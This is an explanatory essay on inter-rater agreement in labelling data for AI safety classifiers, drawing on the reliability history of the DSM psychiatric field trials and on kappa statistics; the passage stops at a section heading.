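# Expert disagreement and the ground truth of AI safety classifiers: lessons from psychiatric diagnosis

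## How safety labels are made and how agreement is measured

A safety classifier is a model that marks a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as safe or unsafe, or assigns it to a category of harm such as self-harm or extremism. AI companies use classifiers to block requests, pass worrying conversations to a more careful model, and count how often their chatbots go wrong. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and its developers test it on other labelled examples. The labels they treat as correct, in training or testing, are the ground truth.

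For many items, nobody can look up the right answer. Whether a chatbot's reply to a despairing user was safe is a matter of judgement, and experienced clinicians who read the same reply often disagree. Psychiatry has had this problem for much longer. Few mental disorders have a biological test that could settle a disputed diagnosis, so psychiatrists have spent decades measuring how often clinicians agree, especially in the field trials of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. In the trials for its fifth edition, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* reports that the reliability of the major depression diagnosis was questionable. The comparison with safety labelling is limited because a clinician can ask another question and watch the patient's face,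 while a safety rater mostly reads fixed text. The rater has less information, but all raters read the same words, so none of their disagreement can come from a patient telling two interviewers different stories.

### From a conversation to a label

Examples of the most serious harms are hard to find for labeling because they are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would therefore contain roughly one of the first kind and five of the second.

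Developers therefore let a model search first, which distorts the sample. For example, a detector might catch 99% of the psychosis and mania messages and wrongly flag only 1% of everything else. In a million messages with 100 real cases, it would find 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Its precision (the share of its flags that are right) would be just under 1%, despite a recall (the share of real cases it catches) of 99%. A stricter detector would send the raters fewer false alarms but miss more real cases, and raters never see the cases a detector misses.

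For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a language model screen 5,000 health conversations for relevance to mental health. Clinicians then checked the selection in two blinded rounds, with conversations already known to be irrelevant hidden among the rest as a control. After this review, 610 conversations remained. Developers also choose cases for their difficulty. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes test sets built around cases that OpenAI's existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

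Raters then apply a label policy, the written definitions and rules for the task. OpenAI calls its policies taxonomies, and they describe what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and should not respond. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a study of the suicide-risk benchmark VERA-MH, describes the process in more detail. Six licensed clinicians trained on a scoring guide with five dimensions, including whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. On each dimension, a clinician could choose "best practice", "suboptimal" (imperfect but unlikely to hurt anyone), "high potential for harm" or, if the user had shown no sign of risk, "not relevant". The worst thing the chatbot did determined the rating. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and the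 researchers checked after every 30 whether the clinicians' ratings were diverging.

Three ratings still have to be combined into one label. Suppose a user hints at self-harm and the chatbot responds with sympathy but doesn't mention a crisis line. Two of three raters call the response unsafe. A majority vote labels it "unsafe", just as it would if all three had agreed. This is a hard label, a single category that doesn't record the dissent. A soft label records the share of votes, so the response enters the dataset as 0.67 unsafe. In adjudication, the raters discuss the case, look for more evidence, or hand it to a senior colleague before a label is chosen. That label may be "safe", since the dissenter may have noticed a line that the other two skimmed, or the raters may discover that the policy doesn't specify whether a crisis line is compulsory.

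Such splits are common. Bentley and colleagues' three clinicians rated 90 conversations on five dimensions and were unanimous on 336 of the 450 ratings, or 74.7%. They split two to one on 113, about a quarter, and the researchers used the majority's rating. All three disagreed on the one remaining rating, so the researchers used the psychologist's. Many projects combine methods like this. For *K-Bench*, a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) started with the most common answer among at least three clinicians. Two members of the research team then reviewed ties and discrepancies against the transcript.

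Experts cannot read everything, so researchers increasingly use expert labels to check an automated judge, a language model that applies the same scoring guide to far more text. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an evaluation in which automated judges scored more than 50,000 simulated conversations for 14 behaviours. Over 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours, and human labelling was one of the checks on the judges.

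Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, point out that human labels have two uses. Classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard learn from them, and benchmarks score models against them. Errors affect the two uses differently. In training, a large dataset offsets much of the harm from random errors, because the classifier fits the pattern that most examples share. But if raters consistently mark frank talk about suicide as unsafe, the classifier will learn to do the same. Expert training sets can also be small. Jafari and colleagues note that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, and in a set of that size one expert's habits may affect the whole set.

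Even random labeling errors in a test set limit the score a classifier can reach, because a correct answer is marked wrong whenever the label is wrong. If the same people label both the training and test sets, a bias they share won't show up in the test score, because the classifier learns the bias in training and is marked correct for repeating it.

### Kappa and its relatives

Reliability is how often independent raters give the same item the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but they will agree on some items by chance.

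| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Rater A: safe | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

They agree on 80 responses. But rater A calls 32% of responses unsafe and rater B 28%. Had they handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, both would have said "unsafe" on 0.32 × 0.28 = 9% of items and "safe" on 0.68 × 0.72 = 49%, which makes 58% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

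kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Intraclass kappa treats the two raters as interchangeable members of a pool, which suits projects where different people rate different items. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996) give the formula in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*. If *a* and *d* are the proportions in the two agreeing cells and *B* is the average of the two disagreeing cells, then kappa = (*ad* − *B*²) / (*ad* − *B*² + *B*). For the table above, *B* is 0.10 and kappa is again 0.52. The two versions give different results when one rater is much stricter. If all 20 disagreements were cases that A called unsafe and B called safe, intraclass kappa would stay at 0.52, but Cohen's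 kappa would rise to 0.55 even though the raters differed systematically. Langenbucher and colleagues advise testing first whether the raters use the category equally often. If they do not, they may be applying different concepts, and a reliability figure means little.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to many raters, to items that some raters skipped, and to ordered scales. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can give more weight to a disagreement between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" than to one between "best practice" and "suboptimal". Bentley and colleagues used alpha, with 0.70 as their threshold for reliable ratings.

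For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Jafari and colleagues asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses on several five-point scales and found ICCs between 0.09 and 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. Even at 0.30, about 70% of the variation came from the raters or from noise. A constant gap between raters lowers some forms of ICC but not others. This matters for automated judges because *When Can We Trust* (Badawi et al., 2026), which used ICCs to compare model judges with human experts on mental health responses, found that the models systematically gave inflated scores.

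### The base rate

The base rate is the share of items that truly belong to a category. Nobody knows the true share in a disputed dataset, so in practice the share of "unsafe" labels stands in for it. Call it *p*. Two raters who both use "unsafe" at rate *p* agree by chance on *p*² + (1 − *p*)² of items, which equals 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*). Putting that into the definition of kappa and rearranging gives

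agreement = 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − kappa)

A kappa of 0.25 is poor, but at a base rate of 36% it still means that raters agree on about 65% of items and disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.75). Chance alone would produce 54% agreement, so a reader who sees only "65% agreement" could easily overrate the labels.

The same raters can also have very different kappas depending on how common unsafe responses are. If two raters each recognise 90% of unsafe responses and 90% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of items whatever the mix. When half the responses are truly unsafe, their kappa is 0.64. When only 5% are, most of their "unsafe" labels are false alarms and kappa falls to 0.25. For this reason, some psychiatric statisticians advised against using kappa when the base rate is 5% or lower.

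That calculation assumes that raters stay equally accurate as the mix of cases changes, but data from Langenbucher and colleagues suggest that they may not. They interviewed 370 people with substance use problems and compared the drug-dependence diagnoses that two editions of the DSM produced for each person. Kappa is calculated the same way for two sets of rules as for two raters. They then varied the base rate by narrowing the sample. Among all 370 people, about 17% had opiate dependence, the two editions agreed on 97% of cases, and kappa was 0.90. Among those who met at least one criterion for opiate dependence, the base rate was around 70% and kappa dropped to 0.73. For alcohol, similar narrowing lowered kappa from 0.65 to 0.44. The wider samples included many people who had barely used the drug in question, and any sensible rule classifies them correctly.

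In safety datasets, kappa depends on both how rare unsafe items are and how hard the items are to label. If difficulty stays the same, kappa falls as unsafe items become rarer. Adding obviously harmless messages also makes unsafe items rarer, but kappa may well rise because those messages are easy to label. A kappa measured on deliberately difficult conversations therefore should not be used to estimate agreement on everyday traffic, or vice versa.

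### How far clinicians agree about chatbot responses

OpenAI's post of October 2025 contains one of the few agreement figures that a leading AI company has published for expert safety ratings. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations. OpenAI measured how often they reached the same conclusion about whether a response was desirable or undesirable, and the answer was 71–77%. The company described this as "fair inter-rater reliability" and gave neither a kappa nor the share of responses that the clinicians found undesirable. What the figure is worth depends on that missing share, as the formula shows:

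| Share of responses undesirable | Agreement by chance | Kappa if clinicians agree on 71% | Kappa if 74% | Kappa if 77% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 74.5% | −0.14 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, gives a kappa of about 0.48 if half the responses were undesirable and about 0.19 if a fifth were. If 15% were undesirable, the clinicians would have agreed no more often than expected by chance. The conversations were difficult, which makes a very low share of undesirable responses less likely, but the share can't be determined from the published figures.

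The share also changes as models improve. On OpenAI's mental health test set, automated graders passed 27% of responses from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 93% from the October version. If clinicians' kappa stayed at 0.48, they would agree on about 79% of the older model's responses and 93% of the newer one's. A company that tracked raw agreement across releases could wrongly conclude that its raters had improved, when the increase came from the change in the chatbot's responses.

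OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) announced an open benchmark made with more than 80 licensed experts. Other groups have also published agreement figures. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same answer on 89.4% of 22,816 comparisons about how well the chatbot had behaved. In a separate set of ratings of how severe the user's risk was, they agreed 75.3% of the time overall and only 65.7% of the time for suicide risk. The severity figures count only exact matches on an ordered scale, so ratings one level apart count as disagreement just as much as ratings at opposite ends.

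The clinicians agreed 98.2% of the time on the chatbot's clinical judgement, but this figure also depends on the base rate. The models on K-Bench's public leaderboard average 99.8 out of 100 on this dimension. If one in a hundred of the transcripts the clinicians rated were failures, two people who each labelled 1% of them as failures at random would agree 98% of the time, and the clinicians' kappa would be about 0.09.

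Bentley and colleagues found a chance-corrected alpha of 0.77 among their clinicians, well above their threshold. Their three raters were unanimous on 75% of ratings, but any two of them agreed on about 83%, because a two-to-one split still contains one agreeing pair. A study could report either figure as "agreement". Chance-corrected scores also depend on the number of categories. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports the same 83% between an automated judge and the majority of experts, with a kappa of 0.67, as expected when two categories are used equally often. With the four categories in VERA-MH, fewer matches occur by chance, so the same raw agreement gives a higher score. Part of the 0.77 may come from the form, which filled in "not relevant" on the other four dimensions when a clinician saw no risk in a conversation.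 One shared judgement could therefore count as five agreements. Bentley and colleagues ran a separate calculation without those ratings.

Comparisons between people and automated judges need similar care, because a consensus is easier to match than another individual. Some individual errors drop out when judgments are combined. In the VERA-MH data, the average clinician matched the consensus about 91% of the time and a fellow clinician only 83%, partly because each clinician's own vote helped form the consensus. K-Bench's judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians, but the two figures measure agreement with different targets. A fairer test would score the judge and a held-out clinician against the same consensus of the other clinicians.

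## What the DSM field trials found

### Schizophrenia in New York and London

Around 1960, American hospitals admitted people with schizophrenia at a rate about 50% higher than hospitals in England and Wales. For manic-depressive psychosis, now called bipolar disorder, the English and Welsh rate was nine times the American one. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* notes that real differences of that size would have been an important clue to the causes of both illnesses. But the differences could also have come from how each country's psychiatrists used the two labels.

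Researchers on the US–UK Diagnostic Project tried to find out whether the gap between American and English diagnoses came from the patients or the labelling. Cooper and colleagues (1969) compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital, and gave the patients a fresh diagnosis alongside the official one. The fresh diagnoses differed less between the two hospitals than the official ones did, so part of the gap came from the labelling. Because some of the gap remained, they concluded that the patients differed too. In *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, a history of the DSM, Surís, Holliday and North (2016) write that London psychiatrists would have diagnosed many of New York's schizophrenia patients as manic-depressive.

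Kendell and colleagues (1971) showed the same videotaped interviews, with three American and five English patients, to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries, so differences between patients could not explain differences in diagnosis. The two audiences disagreed sharply about some patients. The Americans had a much broader concept of schizophrenia, which included part of what the British called depression and substantial parts of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder. A kappa measured inside one hospital can completely fail to reflect this kind of disagreement, because two New York psychiatrists who share the broad concept may agree with each other very well.

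Agreement between colleagues was not good either. In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) recalculated the results of six earlier studies as kappas. Across 18 diagnostic categories, the kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss found reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, alcoholism and organic brain syndrome (mental symptoms with a physical cause in the brain). They called it no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for the rest. They argued that reliability limits validity, because a consistent system may still be wrong but "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid".

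Robert Spitzer was already working on a remedy. DSM-II, the manual then in use, described many disorders vaguely, and Spitzer's group was writing explicit criteria that listed symptoms and specified which ones a patient must have to receive a diagnosis. Around the time the article appeared, the American Psychiatric Association made Spitzer chair of the task force for DSM-III.

### DSM-III: 281 adults and some very small groups

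DSM-III, published in 1980, put clinical syndromes such as schizophrenia and depression on Axis I, and personality disorders and specific developmental disorders on Axis II. Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979) reported phase one of the trial, with 281 adult patients, in *DSM-III field trials*. When two clinicians judged the same interview, the overall kappa was 0.78 for Axis I and 0.61 for Axis II. When they interviewed the patient separately, and so might hear different answers, kappa was 0.66 for Axis I and 0.54 for Axis II.

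Spitzer, Forman and Nee saw an improvement on the first two editions and suggested that the new explicit criteria were one reason for it. Their trial could not test this, because nobody in it used DSM-II. According to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, studies before DSM-III had found that criteria and structured interviews had mixed effects on reliability.

Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, found the trial's published results far less even than the overall figures suggest. The developers had invited clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently and send in the results. Many disorders appeared only a few times. In phase one, six of the 13 Axis I kappas for children were 1.0, but three of those six were based on a single patient each, one on two patients and two on four. Kappa is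 1.0 if two clinicians happen to agree on the only child in the sample with a particular disorder and neither gives that diagnosis to anyone else.

The trial also measured agreement on broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one, they counted as agreeing perfectly, because both had chosen a personality disorder. The equivalent in a safety dataset would be counting "instructions for self-harm" and "encouragement of self-harm" as the same label. That is reasonable if the classifier only needs the broad class, but the resulting kappa is little evidence of how well experts agree on the finer labels.

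Reliability did not generally improve in phase two, which used a more developed draft. Of the four comparisons Kirk and Kutchins could make between the phases (adults and children, on each axis), three showed lower average reliability in phase two. In a related study, clinicians who diagnosed patients from written case summaries agreed less than the clinicians in the field trial had. This study is the part of the DSM-III work closest to safety labelling, because every rater read the same text and none could ask follow-up questions.

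The manual described reliability for most classes as "quite good" in both phases and higher than under DSM-I and DSM-II. Kirk and Kutchins point out that no study had directly compared DSM-III with either earlier edition. The natural comparison was with the six studies that Spitzer and Fleiss had reanalysed, but those had different patients, raters and methods.

### DSM-III-R and DSM-IV: selected patients and taped interviews

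By the mid-1980s many psychiatrists thought the reliability problem was solved, and the association announced no reliability trial for the 1987 revision, DSM-III-R. But several of its developers ran their own large study, mainly to test a structured interview, in which the clinician works through a fixed set of questions. Kirk and Kutchins report that pairs of trained interviewers assessed 592 people at six American sites and one German site. Kappas for the different diagnoses averaged 0.61 among the 390 psychiatric patients (range 0.40 to 0.86) and 0.37 among the 202 people recruited outside psychiatric care (range 0.19 to 0.59).

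The manual and the interview were the same in both groups, so the people being diagnosed probably account for much of the difference. Disorders are rarer outside psychiatric care, which tends to lower kappa, and the cases there are often milder and closer to the diagnostic threshold. Reporting only one kappa for DSM-III-R would have hidden this gap, which is as large as many of the supposed differences between editions.

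According to Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, the researchers who ran the DSM-IV trials, by contrast, mainly wanted to know how many patients would gain or lose a diagnosis if the criteria changed. They worked in specialist settings, with carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews. Reliability was a secondary aim, and where they did measure it, two clinicians often watched a videotape of the same interview.

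One planned reliability study called for clinicians to diagnose videotaped cases of varying ambiguity. Spitzer objected that it was unlikely to show how reliable DSM-IV was, and Kirk and Kutchins thought it might only confirm that clinicians agree less on ambiguous cases. No results from the reliability studies had been published when the manual received final approval in 1993.

### DSM-5: ordinary interviews by two clinicians

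The association wanted to know how the DSM-5 criteria would work in ordinary practice. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design. Eleven academic centres took part, seven with adult patients and four with children and adolescents. Staff screened 7,789 patients as they came through the clinics and excluded nobody for having several disorders at once. Of these patients, 2,246 completed a first diagnostic interview, and over 86% of that group returned for a second.

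Each patient saw two clinicians, drawn at random from those at the centre, who had never met the patient. Neither clinician knew why the patient was in the sample or what the other had concluded. The second interview followed between four hours and two weeks after the first, which left little time for patients to recover or develop a new disorder. The 279 clinicians included psychiatrists, psychologists, counsellors, social workers and nurses. They had brief training, comparable to what any clinician could get once the manual was published. They interviewed in their usual way and then recorded the patient's symptoms on a computerised checklist.

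Clarke and colleagues wanted the standard error of each kappa to be below 0.1. For a disorder that affects 5% of patients, that required 28 people with the disorder, so a random sample would have needed 560 patients. No single centre could manage that in the time available. The researchers therefore sorted patients into groups, or strata, by their existing diagnosis or symptoms, and sampled each group separately, aiming for about 50 patients in each. Anyone who fitted several groups went into the rarest. In Houston, 47% of patients qualified for the post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) group, but only 18% were placed in it, because many of the others also had a rarer condition, such as a mild traumatic brain injury.

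This kind of sampling makes rare disorders look common, which would distort kappa. To undo the distortion, Clarke and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the clinic's patients. If *D* is the weighted share of patients on whom the two clinicians disagreed, and *P* is the weighted share of positive diagnoses, then

kappa = 1 − *D* / (2*P*(1 − *P*))

This is intraclass kappa estimated for the whole clinic. A safety team that oversamples conversations flagged for self-harm could use the same method to estimate rater agreement on everyday traffic. Raters would also need to label a random sample of unflagged conversations, and the team would need to know each group's share of traffic.

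Regier and colleagues obtained usable kappas for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children and adolescents. They rated five very good (0.60–0.79), nine good (0.40–0.59), six questionable (0.20–0.39) and three unacceptable (below 0.20). None reached 0.80, the threshold for excellent. For eight more diagnoses, no centre had enough patients for a precise estimate.

The totals count adult and child versions of a disorder separately, so major depression appears twice among the six questionable diagnoses. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a proposed new diagnosis, makes up two of the three unacceptable ones. Psychiatric News (2012), the association's newspaper, reported that the developers had either substantially revised the unacceptable diagnoses or stopped proposing them for the manual.

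| Diagnosis (adults) | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Rating | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | Very good | 0.69, 0.63 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45–0.67 | Good | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.43–0.66 | Good | 0.75, 0.34 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 | Good | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | Questionable | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
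| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | Questionable | 0.20 |

Intraclass kappa is also the chance that the second clinician makes a diagnosis if the first one did, minus the chance if the first one didn't. In Houston, clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 42% of patients, with a kappa of 0.69. A patient who received the diagnosis from the first clinician had about an 82% chance of receiving it from the second, and a patient who didn't had a 13% chance. Major depression had a kappa of 0.25 and a prevalence of 36%, so the chance of a second diagnosis was 52% for patients the first clinician had diagnosed and 27% for the rest.

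Agreement varied widely between sites (last column of the table). Bipolar I disorder had a kappa of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence intervals don't overlap, or to base rates, which were almost the same (25% and 28%). Some of the Mayo patients came from a specialist mood clinic, where clinicians may have had more practice with the diagnosis. Regier and colleagues advise caution with the combined kappa of 0.56, which doesn't reflect the agreement at either site.

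Borderline personality disorder had a kappa of 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Base rates can't explain this gap, because the diagnosis was rarer in Toronto (4% against 8%), which by itself would tend to lower kappa. The mix of other patients at each site may matter more. Most of the other groups that Toronto recruited had psychotic disorders, which are fairly easy to tell apart from borderline personality disorder. Houston recruited people with PTSD, depression and alcohol problems, which often overlap with it. The difficulty of applying a safety label also depends on the other items being rated. It is easier to identify text that encourages self-harm among recipes than among sad poems.

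Both clinicians for any one patient worked at the same centre, so the trial measured agreement within each centre and then averaged the results. If Toronto's psychiatrists had used a broader concept of schizophrenia than San Antonio's, as New York's once did compared with London's, neither centre's kappa would have shown the difference. Similarly, if a safety dataset's raters all come from one company or one clinic, their agreement can't show whether raters elsewhere would apply the labels differently.

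### Why the fall from DSM-III is not a decline

Before the DSM-5 results came out, Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), two of whom had worked on the DSM-III trial, wrote in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* that any kappa below 0.6 would be a cause for concern. They argued that the DSM-III trial's Axis I kappa of 0.66 from separate interviews showed what clinicians could achieve in real practice. Only five of the 23 DSM-5 diagnoses reached 0.6. But the two trials differed in almost every respect that affects kappa, and most of the differences favoured DSM-III.

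The DSM-III clinicians chose which patients to assess, and the developers trusted them to report every result and to keep their diagnoses independent. In a reply to the letter, the DSM-5 team argued that letting clinicians choose patients and weak blinding both tend to inflate kappa. Clinicians may well pick clear cases without meaning to, and colleagues may mention a patient to each other over lunch. The DSM-5 researchers prevented both by assigning patients at random and having each clinician enter the diagnosis directly into a central computer system.

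The samples were also very different. Among 281 adults, about 14 would have a disorder with a prevalence of 5%, half the number Clarke and colleagues calculated they needed. According to the reply, only three DSM-III diagnoses seem to have had 25 or more cases: affective disorders as a whole (kappa 0.59), major affective disorders (0.65) and personality disorders as a whole (0.54). The original reports gave no confidence intervals. Small samples can push a kappa up or down, so they don't explain why the earlier figures were higher, but they made many of those figures too imprecise to compare with others.

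All three of those diagnoses were also broad classes. The closest DSM-III counterpart to the 0.28 for major depression is the 0.65 for major affective disorders, a class that included bipolar disorder. If one clinician diagnosed bipolar disorder and another diagnosed depression in the same patient, this would have counted as agreement in 1979 but disagreement in 2011.

Comorbidity, in which a patient has several disorders, also made agreement harder. DSM-III avoided much of this problem with a hierarchy in which a more serious condition, such as schizophrenia or major depression, displaced a lesser one, such as generalized anxiety. Later editions removed many of these rules because the rules discarded useful information, and the DSM-5 researchers encouraged clinicians to record every disorder they found. At Houston, most patients with PTSD, depression, an alcohol problem or generalized anxiety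 had more than one of the four. Regier and colleagues describe how this could produce the Houston results. If one clinician finds all four disorders and another decides that PTSD explains all the symptoms, they agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three.

Safety raters face the same choice whenever a conversation can carry several harm labels. If one rater ticks only the most serious harm and another ticks every harm that applies, their agreement on the secondary labels will be poor even if they understood the conversation in the same way. Policy writers can prevent this by stating whether raters should choose one label or all that apply.

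Comparison with DSM-IV is harder still, because clinicians in its reliability studies often judged the same taped interview. Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues, who designed the new trial, pointed out in *Moving Toward DSM-5* (2010) that reliability among observers of one interview leaves out two major sources of error: interviewers apply the criteria differently, and patients give different answers from one day to the next.

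The best evidence that design mattered comes from two diagnoses in the DSM-5 trial. Major depression had the same criteria as in DSM-IV, so new wording cannot have made it less reliable. For generalized anxiety disorder, Regier and colleagues applied both the old and the proposed criteria to their data, and reliability hardly changed. Kirk and Kutchins had found this kind of direct comparison missing for DSM-III. It covers only one diagnosis at one site, but the patients and clinicians are the same for both sets of criteria, unlike in a comparison between separate trials.

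None of this proves that reliability stayed level from 1979 to 2011. Nobody knows how much each difference in design affected the results, and they could be masking a real decline in some diagnoses. Clinicians may instead have agreed this poorly about depression all along, with earlier trials designed too favourably to reveal it. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* points out that the diagnosis has always covered a wide range of people, from severely disabled inpatients to people who never seek treatment.

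Developers of safety classifiers can make the same mistake when they revise a label policy. If agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after the revision, but the second batch of conversations was easier or the raters had started to discuss cases, the new policy may have contributed nothing to the increase. Developers could test its effect by applying both versions to the same conversations, with comparable raters randomly assigned to each version.

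### What counts as a good kappa

In January 2012 the statistician Helena Chmura Kraemer and four colleagues running the DSM-5 trial published a short article, "DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?" They were still analysing the trial's results at the time, according to Psychiatric News. They argued that psychiatrists should not expect more agreement than doctors achieve in the rest of medicine, and gave three examples in which doctors had examined the same patients twice. Kappas were 0.36–0.60 for detecting anaemia from the inner eyelid, 0.39–0.43 for skin infections in children and 0.07–0.26 for pelvic examinations. On that basis they called a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

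Spitzer, Williams and Endicott objected that three studies are too few to establish a medical standard. The researchers who did the skin infection study had themselves called its reliability poor. Spitzer and colleagues preferred the scale of Joseph Fleiss, co-author of the 1974 paper, on which anything below 0.4 is poor, and said they had followed it when they reported the DSM-III results.

| Kappa | Spitzer and colleagues, following Fleiss | Kraemer's group, January 2012 | DSM-5 results |
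|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Good | "Almost miraculous" | Excellent |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Good if above 0.7 | "Cause for celebration" | Very good |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Not poor, but below "good" | Realistic goal | Good |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Poor | Acceptable | Questionable |
| Below 0.2 | Poor | Below acceptable | Unacceptable |

A critical response in Psychiatric Times called the proposal to label kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 "acceptable" "a drastic lowering of the bar" and a return to the days of DSM-II. In one respect, this comparison understated how low the proposed bar was, since studies from before DSM-III had a mean kappa of 0.52. By the time the results appeared, the label for 0.2 to 0.4 had changed to "questionable", which was closer to the critics' position.

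Eighteen years earlier, Kirk and Kutchins had accused Spitzer of moving the standards in the other direction. The 1974 paper set no fixed thresholds, so they matched its verdicts to the kappas it reported and found that the ranges overlapped. The paper had described averages of about 0.4 as "poor", 0.5 as "no better than fair" and 0.7 as "only satisfactory", and a kappa of 0.60 could have fallen under any of the three. The kappas for DSM-III were higher on average but ranged from 0 to 1, and its developers wrote of "quite good" and "extremely good" reliability. Kirk and Kutchins saw a motive in this, because poor reliability had been used to argue for a new manual and good reliability was now being used to argue for adopting it.

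Their criticism of the language is convincing, but their conclusion that reliability had hardly improved in three decades is weaker. It relies on comparing kappas from studies with different patients and methods, which is the fault they find in the DSM-III developers' claims. Comparisons with DSM-5 need the same caution. A simple average of its 23 kappas is about 0.41, lower than the 0.52 that Spitzer and Fleiss had considered not good, but several are for newly proposed diagnoses that psychiatrists had never used before.

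Kraemer's group had a good argument for judging a kappa by how it was obtained. A 0.5 from two separate interviews with unselected patients may reflect better criteria than a 0.7 from a shared videotape of clear cases. Rare disorders also deserve some allowance, because low base rates tend to reduce kappa. But a disagreement affects a patient the same way however often doctors in other specialties disagree. Kraemer told Psychiatric News that finding good treatments and risk factors depends on the diagnosis, and that policymakers should worry if patients are treated for conditions they don't have. Both concerns are reasons to base the standard on the consequences of a wrong label.

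Clinicians can often disagree about a diagnosis whose reliability is rated "good". *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* lists alcohol use disorder among the common diagnoses that a patient can reliably receive at a first visit. In Houston, its prevalence was 29% and its kappa was 0.40, just inside the "good" range. At those values, a patient diagnosed by one clinician had only about a 57% chance of receiving the same diagnosis from the other. The editorial also equates a kappa of 0.46, the figure for schizophrenia, with 85% agreement about an illness that affects 10% of patients. But if both clinicians diagnose it in 10% of patients, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17, and a kappa of 0.46 requires about 90% agreement.

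Anyone who reports agreement on safety labels can avoid much of this argument by giving the kappa, the base rate and the chance that a second rater would repeat an "unsafe" label. Suppose that chance is 57%. A team that uses the classifier to select conversations for human review might accept it, since a person will check the label anyway. A team that blocks users based on a single label probably should not, however the scale describes that level of agreement.

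## The case for majority vote

Teams that label safety data by majority vote usually assume that most items have a right answer and that most disagreement is error. One rater skims a long conversation, another misses a sarcastic remark, and a third clicks the wrong box. If they make mistakes on different items, the majority label is more likely to be right than any single rater's. Voting is also cheap because it requires no meetings or senior expert, and anyone with the individual ratings can reproduce the labels.

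Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, hired six crowdworkers for $416 to mark hostility towards immigrants in 5,000 German TikTok comments. Several crowdworkers rated each of the 1,200 comments in the test set, and the majority's answer became the label. An expert who had not seen those labels then rated 120 of the comments. The crowdworkers' kappa with one another averaged 0.47, but the expert's kappa was 0.65 with individual crowdworkers and 0.73 with their majority. One would expect this pattern if each crowdworker saw roughly what the expert saw and added some mistakes. However, the sample is small and the increase from 0.65 to 0.73 is modest.

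### How safety datasets use votes

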